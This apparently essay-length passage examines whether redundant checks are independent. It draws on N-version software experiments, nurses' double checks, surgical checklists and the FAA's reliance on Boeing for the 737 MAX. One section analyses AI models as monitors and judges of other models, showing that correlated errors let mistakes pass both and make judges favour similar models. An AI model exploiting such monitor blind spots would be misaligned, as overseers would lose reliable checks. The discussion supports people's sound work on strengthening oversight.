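In another shared mistake, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. That works in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it wrong in borderline cases. This mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs, so the same mistake need not lead to the same failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that, conversely, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Some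 inputs were hard, and different people got them wrong in different ways.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out the mathematics of this. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random, without letting one choice affect the other, and run both on a random input. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

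P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the mean difficulty, which is also the average program's failure rate, so the first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Inputs are hardly ever all equally hard, so we should expect two programs to fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers have never met.

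Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, that 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1 input in 10,000. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 1 in 1,000 of all inputs. The formula gives the same answer, with 0.0001 from the squared mean and 0.0009 from the variance.

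Once one program has failed, the other has a 10% chance of failing too, because the first failure means the input is hard. In the two-check formula given earlier, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09. When failures are rare, even a correlation this small can make joint failures ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a wider spread of difficulty, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. They had to invent the spread because nobody had measured one, so the size of the gap between five and 17 matters more than the exact numbers.

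Majority voting makes failure more likely on an input where more than half of programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single program fails 60% of the time, a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time, and a vote among five about 68%. Eckhardt and Lee thought such inputs were unlikely in practice. But if most people share a misconception, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

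### Making the second check hard in different places

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to programs written by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Each method therefore has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

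Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the earlier example, a tenth of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for both, the two programs fail together on 1 input in 1,000, as before. If only half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 1 in 2,000. If none are the same, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

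It is difficult to know beforehand which differences between programs will help prevent shared faults. Knight and Leveson's programs differed in structure, algorithms and length, and some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart, but in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention different programming languages as one way for managers to force programs to differ. This might help with errors that one language makes likely, but not with errors such as forgetting that points in a line can form two different angles, which a programmer could make in any language.

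Keeping teams apart can also limit useful communication. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict conversation between its software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that conversation as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used separately written software in the A320 and its successors, but did not rely on it to get the aircraft certified.

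Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the software must be as reliable as an airliner's. Airliner software is supposed to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. By the statistical method that Littlewood and colleagues describe, being 99% confident of that from testing alone would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years.

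### The critics, and the case for several versions

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises written without a disciplined method, and that Knight and Leveson had not tested them enough. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also claimed that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

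Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that the critics relied on most had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities tested for this and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that ran it.

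Knight and Leveson make the stronger argument here, though a stricter process might still reduce joint failures somewhat. They said their result held for one problem and might not extend to others.

Mark Joseph raised a subtler objection, that a set of programs gives a wrong result only when a majority make *similar* errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but in a safety check two different wrong answers are a fairly good outcome, because somebody will notice the disagreement and investigate. The distinction made little difference to their data, because the results were identical when the programs voted on each part of the output separately.

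Extra versions still reduced failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average set of three that voted on the answer failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the set would have failed on about 1. In the NASA study, voting among three versions cut failures from about 6,000 in a million to 200. The software researcher Les Hatton has argued that several versions can still outperform one good one, and these figures support his argument if cost is ignored.

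Budgets are usually limited, and Knight and Leveson complained that hardly anybody had checked whether the money spent on extra versions would do more good if spent on better testing. Writing extra versions has since become much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

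### Whether one AI model is an independent check on another

The same question arises whenever a developer has a model examine another model or itself, as when Anthropic had Claude review Claude's transcripts. Using a different company's model might seem to solve this.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the available models are. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

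Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

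Chance is a fairly low baseline here, because wrong options on an exam vary in how tempting they are, and two students who both fail a question will also often pick the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. The 60% covers only cases in which both models failed, so it doesn't measure how often a second model misses an error. It is closer to the chance that nobody notices the error when both fail, since two models that give the same wrong answer leave no disagreement to investigate.

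The consequences are clearest when one model grades another without an answer key. The judge marks a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it would have answered differently.

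In a simulation, models screened job applicants for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had chosen independently, all 20 would have rejected about 0.3% of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, all 20 rejected about 20%. Some of these applicants may have deserved rejection, but the other 19 firms clearly offered much less of a second chance than 19 independent firms would have.

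Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at judges more closely. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and higher scores mean they make more of the same mistakes.

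Nine judge models then graded 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, again without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. After the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking is therefore not enough to make the judge impartial.

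Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers worry that people will hand more oversight to AI as models' errors become harder to spot, while those errors are also becoming more alike.

Two better models can let fewer errors through than two worse ones even when their misses are more correlated. To illustrate with made-up figures, if two models each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 15% of errors get past both. If two models each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, only about 6% do. But the second model in the better pair misses 64% of the errors that get past the first, compared with 51% in the weaker pair. A developer who sees fewer errors getting through could easily overestimate how much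 the second check contributes.

Both studies are limited as evidence about safety checks because they rely mainly on exam questions and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. Neither shows that similarity causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how good it is. Goel and colleagues add that checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one, so a model might catch an error it would have made itself. Checking is probably easier for a monitor looking for a forbidden network connection, but may well not be for one deciding whether an argument is sound.

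A developer choosing a model as a checker should therefore look at how well it handles the errors of the model it will check. Program 22 outdoing program 20 is an example of why this matters. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of model and judge against questions with known answers. They also want leaderboards to publish how much models' errors overlap, which would take little extra work because leaderboards already give every model the same questions.

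## Two nurses checking one dose, and the surgical checklist

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them, especially in children's wards, where the dose often depends on the child's weight. The two nurses usually stand side by side, often with other patients waiting, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers worked apart. Researchers can watch the nurses' checks as they happen, so medicine has some of the most direct evidence on how people carry out a second check.

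### One calculation, checked two ways

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 12 kg, and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre. The child should get 180 mg (15 × 12), which is 7.5 ml (180 ÷ 24). The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and calculates 315 mg, or about 13.1 ml.

In a primed check, she shows her colleague the syringe and asks him to confirm that it holds 315 mg in 13.1 ml. He correctly divides 315 by 24, agrees and signs, and the child gets 75% too much. In an independent check, he starts from the prescription and the child's chart without hearing her answer. He gets 7.5 ml, and they have to find out why they disagree. But if the chart gives the wrong weight, they will agree on the wrong dose even if neither influences the other.

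The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, recommends independent checks for selected high-risk drugs. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* warns against holding up a syringe and announcing that it contains five units of insulin, because the second person then looks for five units. ISMP also cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

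### What nurses did on nine children's wards

Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, led the largest study of how nurses do these checks. Her team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in one hospital, and published the results in 2021. A reviewer compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

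Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). They skipped the check or left it incomplete for the other 231 (6.5%). A manager who counted completed double checks would have seen compliance of over 93%. The policy explicitly told nurses not to share details before or during the check, and it included a flow chart of who should do what.

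The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. The errors on double-checked doses were not significantly less serious either. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so an error was not necessarily dangerous.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, takes this as confirmation that double-checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit, which is a little stronger than the data allow. The comparison group was only 231 doses, and some of those had a partial check. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the results were compatible with double-checking doing anything from cutting the odds of an error by about a third to raising them by about a fifth. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though a large one is unlikely.

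The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks. It included only 43, seven of which nurses did when no rule required them. These were too few to analyse separately, so the researchers had to combine them with the primed checks.

Another result complicates the case against primed checks. Policy left the double check optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure may get a more attentive answer than one who asks because the form requires a second signature. Nurses who ask for help may also be more careful anyway, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

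Doctors may benefit from something similar. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises a randomised trial in six French emergency departments in which doctors regularly described their patients to each other. A colleague who has just heard the first doctor's account is certainly primed by it, but can still ask a question the first doctor had not considered. Hearing the first answer is probably most harmful when the second person only has to agree with it.

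### Why nurses share the answer

Time is an obvious reason. In the Sydney study, a check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding her. The team estimated that these checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checking as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. The researchers judged the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the procedure for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is reasonable if somebody checked the dose properly on Wednesday, but if that check missed an error and everyone since has relied on it, the patient gets the same wrong dose every day, with two signatures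 each time.

People skip much of the double check even when they know researchers are testing them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in December 2025, staff looked for hazards while giving an opioid. The median participant completed one of the double check's seven items. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

### What happened when a hospital stopped requiring the second check

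Removing required double checks should do little harm if they have little benefit. An American children's intensive care unit tried letting one nurse check high-risk drugs alone. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, the hospital had first run four projects to improve how well staff followed the double-check procedure, but medication errors had not fallen. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months of single checking.

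The failure of the four projects is nearly as informative as the removal, because better compliance should have reduced errors if the check had been valuable but neglected. However, many hospitals count errors from the reports that staff file. When a hospital removes the second nurse, the count could stay level either because one nurse is as safe as two or because fewer people are there to notice a mistake.

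Overall, there is little good research on double-checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Nurses' compliance with double-checking rules ranged from 52% to 97%. Only three studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) adds that five of the studies relied at least partly on self-reports or incident reports, which can miss errors.

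Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but thought hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. Both positions are defensible because the studies mostly tested a procedure that ISMP does not recommend.

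### Planted errors

Researchers can learn more by planting errors and counting how many of them nurses catch. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. In some pairs one nurse checked the drugs alone, and in the others both nurses checked them.

| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
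|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

Adding a second nurse eliminated the wrong-vial error, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Seven of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two of 22 nurses working alone. This result is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The wrong dose was probably harder to catch because nurses had to redo the calculation to spot it, whereas they could spot a wrong vial by reading the label.

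If two nurses each catch 54% of wrong vials and their misses are independent, together they should catch about 79% (1 − 0.46²). The pairs in the trial did better than that, though the numbers are small. Talking may reveal an error that neither nurse would have found alone, but it can also lead a pair to miss one. In some pairs, one nurse had doubts and the other wrongly reassured or hurried her.

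ISMP distinguishes two kinds of error by how likely a second person is to catch them. Some come from one person's thinking, such as a slip in multiplication, and a colleague will rarely make the same slip. Others come from the surroundings, such as two drugs in nearly identical packaging, and a colleague may well make the same mistake. ISMP Canada, its sister organisation, goes further and treats errors of the first kind as independent between people. That is probably too optimistic. Some calculations are harder than others, and both nurses are more likely to get those wrong, as in Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs.

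ISMP also calculates that a double check that catches 95% of errors will reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%, but the 95% comes from studies of pharmacies. The lowest share of errors caught in ISMP's list of studies is 15%, for second nurses who were supposed to notice that a drug was meant for another patient, using a checklist that did not specifically mention the patient's identity. When the checklist included an instruction to verify it, they caught 80%. Telling the checker exactly what to compare can evidently matter more than adding a checker.

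### The first trial of independent checks

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published the first trial to test whether independent double checking catches more errors than a single check. The researchers gave 82 nurses from two children's hospitals simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Each pair of nurses did both kinds of check, in random order. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double checks caught 78%. After adjustment, the relative improvement was 11%.

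Adding a second nurse reduced missed errors, but by much less than independence would predict. If each nurse misses about 34% of errors and the misses are independent, both should miss about 12% (0.34²), but the pairs missed 22%. The second nurse therefore delivered about half the predicted improvement, even though the nurses were supervised and clearly told not to share answers.

The averages hide a big difference between experienced and less experienced nurses. Experienced nurses caught 63% of errors alone and 83% with an independent double check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% with a double check. That drop was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, correlated misses alone can't explain it, and somebody must have been checking less carefully.

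The researchers found signs of this. Less experienced nurses did much better when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, knowing that someone would check after them. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing, and it is half of the mutual reliance that Sagan warned about.

Westbrook's 2026 article is less clear about this trial. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to catch planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. She is also building a coalition to end mandatory double-checking, so her summary is best read alongside the trial's figures.

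Her practical objection is still serious, because nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do independent checks on a busy ward.

ISMP recommends doing fewer checks and choosing them more carefully. For example, a hospital might find that the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, while nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the right day of treatment. Having one of those people check the treatment day instead would need no extra staff and would cover an error that everybody currently misses. For confirming the right drug and patient at the bedside, ISMP prefers a barcode scanner, which works the same way whether or not a colleague is also checking.

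### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items repeat an earlier check, such as confirming the patient's identity, while others remind the team of a step it may not have taken yet, such as giving antibiotics. The checks are not independent, because everyone hears everyone else's answers.

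*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half. Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly, and the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then made the same kind of comparison across nearly the whole province.

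| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario changes were not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have helped. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, which would be well worth having, though they rule out a fall anywhere near as large as the one Haynes and colleagues saw.

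One explanation is that Ontario's staff recorded the checklist as done without really doing it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The Sydney wards show that a high compliance rate can mean little. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply only among patients with a complete checklist. But staff are less likely to finish a checklist in a desperate emergency, and Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients explain much of the gap.

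Two facts count against this explanation. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it around the deadline. And deaths fell in the eight original hospitals even though many patients there didn't receive all six of the basic safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked. The share who did rose from 34% to only 57%.

Alternatively, the first study may have overstated the effect. It had no control group, so its estimate would have included the effect of anything else that improved in those hospitals. Staff knew they were being studied, and each hospital had a local project leader and management support. Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after design, but that makes their result more striking, because surgery tends to get safer over time anyway. When they published, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist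 worked.

The checklist's effect may also depend on a hospital's starting conditions. In the four hospitals in poorer countries, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, one of them in Toronto, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. These four had fewer than 2,000 patients in each period, so the difference was roughly five deaths. The evidence that the checklist saved lives in hospitals like Ontario's was therefore weak from the start, although complications fell significantly in the richer hospitals.

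Deaths in Ontario fell only slightly even among patients who stayed in hospital, so the high share of patients who went home the same day (61%, compared with about 10% in the first study) does not seem to explain the result. Urbach and colleagues report that the death rate among those who stayed was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly above the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and 1.58% afterwards. A fall as steep as the one Haynes and colleagues found would have meant roughly 330 fewer deaths among these patients in three months. The actual difference was about 54, and may have been chance.

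The most plausible explanation is that the checklist helps most where teams often forget basic steps, and that the first study overestimated the average benefit. Urbach and colleagues had only the hospitals' own compliance figures, so it remains unknown how much benefit Ontario lost through careless use. Neither study counted how often a team stopped to read the list and found something wrong.

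## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A new airliner may not carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA examines part of the design itself and authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve the rest on its behalf. This arrangement is called delegated certification.

The FAA relied on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two MAXs later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down. Some of the FAA staff whose judgement the approval depended on did not know about the version of MCAS that the MAX carried.

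Two investigations reconstructed the approvals. A team invited by the FAA, with members from the FAA itself, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The two accounts largely agree, but the committee's staff had read the earlier review and cite it, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

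### Why the FAA delegates

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's airliner programmes, some of them new to the work. They had to approve the work the FAA had kept and also audit the work it had delegated. Delegation gives a regulator access to experts it could not easily hire, and most of the world's aviation authorities use it.

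In principle, the manufacturer shows that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA decides whether it does. When the FAA delegates that decision, one Boeing employee can present the evidence of compliance and another can approve it. The second employee may use different methods and reach an honest conclusion, but is not financially or managerially independent of Boeing.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work as the project went on. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's unit had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 (32%) and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87%), four months before the FAA certified the aircraft. The final share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Which tasks the FAA delegated, and what it knew about them at the time, therefore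 matter more than how many it delegated.

### The early safety assessment

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent. When a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

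Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make, and told the FAA that it would not activate often. Because Boeing also presented MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim system, it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

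The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed. Pilots and autopilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, or balance it so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt. The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use if its technical staff had known the details, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column. Knowing about the two crashes may make the danger seem more obvious than it was, but the reviewers were at least describing an existing procedure.

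Boeing's safety assessment classed a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", which meant that its probability had to be below one in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a fault by one in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. The fault itself therefore only had to be rarer than one in 10,000:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

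The reviewers objected that the figure of one in 1,000 came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it here was not standard practice. A more basic problem is that the multiplication assumes a fault can do harm only in those conditions. A broken sensor can send the computer readings that indicate an emergency during ordinary flight, and both accidents happened within about twelve minutes of take-off.

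The FAA could not easily have noticed any of this. Boeing submitted only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The detailed analysis, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

### The change in 2016

During test flights, Boeing found that the MAX also handled badly when close to a stall at low speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Revision C of the software requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its safety assessment after Revision C because it had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment.

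Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA detailing the increase in MCAS's power, according to a timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA had planned to review MCAS itself but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process, Insurance Journal (2020) reports from the same timeline.

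| Who | What they did | What they knew about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification engineers | Kept the MCAS safety documents for their own review, then delegated them | Key engineers did not know about the 2016 change |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Gave the final approval | Had a safety assessment that covered only the high-speed version |
| FAA flight-test staff | Took part in test flights | Knew about the 2016 change |
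| FAA training board | Evaluated the training that Boeing proposed for pilots | Not fully aware of what MCAS did |

The FAA's flight-test staff therefore had information that its engineers needed, but evidently nobody made sure they passed it on. Boeing's documents made this gap harder to notice because they were mostly revisions of documents for the previous 737, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. The reviewers thought that even somebody who read everything Boeing submitted would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail.

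It is hard to blame the accidents mainly on delegation, because if the FAA had kept the final approval and its engineers had read the same documents, they would probably have approved the same design. The reviewers nevertheless believed that FAA involvement would have led to a safer one. Both can be true if involvement means questioning Boeing's engineers and watching tests as well as reading the documents Boeing submits.

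The training board had a similar problem. A draft of the pilots' manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, at about the time of Revision D. There was no formal process for getting everyone affected to agree to this. The board could not judge whether pilots needed training on a function it did not fully know about, and it had no way of knowing that information was missing.

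### One sensor

MCAS depended on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had one on each side. It didn't compare the two readings, though doing so would have been a simple independent check. The FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues it had reviewed.

Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not evaluate milder failures or update the analysis after adding MCAS. This is a poor way to set priorities because milder failures are much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor fails independently on one flight in 100,000. Both would fail on one flight in 10 billion, so a failure of the one sensor that MCAS is using would be 100,000 times as common.

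The FAA's own rules contributed to the omission. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to assess the parts it changes and any parts that the change affects. Boeing hadn't changed the sensors and MCAS didn't affect them, so the rules didn't require Boeing to assess them, even though the danger came from their effect on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules, and recommended that assessments also cover parts that affect a change.

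### Four seconds

If MCAS activated by mistake, Boeing relied on the pilots to correct it. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome this. A pilot who took eight seconds would face about twice as much.

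The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. The three-second part dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It may suit a test pilot who knows which fault is coming, but a NASA study found that working airline pilots took much longer, even for faults they expected. FAA guidance made the number easy to accept, since it required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was less than one second.

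Boeing got the number from the FAA, and the FAA could accept Boeing's assessment because it used the FAA's number. Each could reasonably think that the other had grounds for it. Even a completely independent team would have made the same mistake working from the same guidance. A simulator test with ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was about to happen would have been a far better check. But nobody designed such a test, because Boeing had not marked MCAS for extra attention to how pilots would cope with it.

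Boeing also assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to balance after each false activation, so it concluded that several activations were no worse than one. The FAA later listed repeated activation as a separate safety issue. Preliminary accident reports suggested to the reviewers that the crews of both aircraft had not responded as Boeing assumed. The crews had faced several alarms at once. The hand wheel for moving the tail back also becomes harder to turn as the tail moves further and the aircraft speeds up, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that resistance.

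After the Lion Air crash, the FAA continued to rely on pilots. In November 2018 it ordered flight manual changes that gave crews a procedure for a stabiliser moving by itself. FAA engineers began their first detailed review of MCAS more than two months after the crash, and some had never had a full picture of the system before. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March 2019.

### The case for delegation, and the evidence against it

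An office with 24 engineers cannot examine everything that 1,500 people produce, which is a good argument for delegation. If the FAA tried, it might spend its time on trivial items and miss the important ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and knows what it is delegating.

The FAA's staff shortage doesn't excuse its handling of MCAS. The FAA had chosen to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but gave up that review late in the process, after Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. A regulator with few engineers has all the more reason to choose carefully what it reviews. But according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. A manufacturer that honestly underestimates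 a change will tell the regulator that the change needs no special attention, so the regulator's check will miss the same error.

The other common defence is the safety record. The FAA said in 2018 that the death rate on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the acting head of the FAA still cited one fatality in ten years, a figure that excluded both MAX crashes because neither airline was American.

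That record is an achievement, and delegation was at least compatible with it. But it is weak evidence of how well delegation works on a new design, because most flights in any year use aircraft that have been flying for a long time, and safety also depends on airlines, pilots, mechanics and air traffic control. The FAA approves few new airliners in a decade, so approvals could get worse for years before the accident figures reflected it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, which is plausible but hard to prove.

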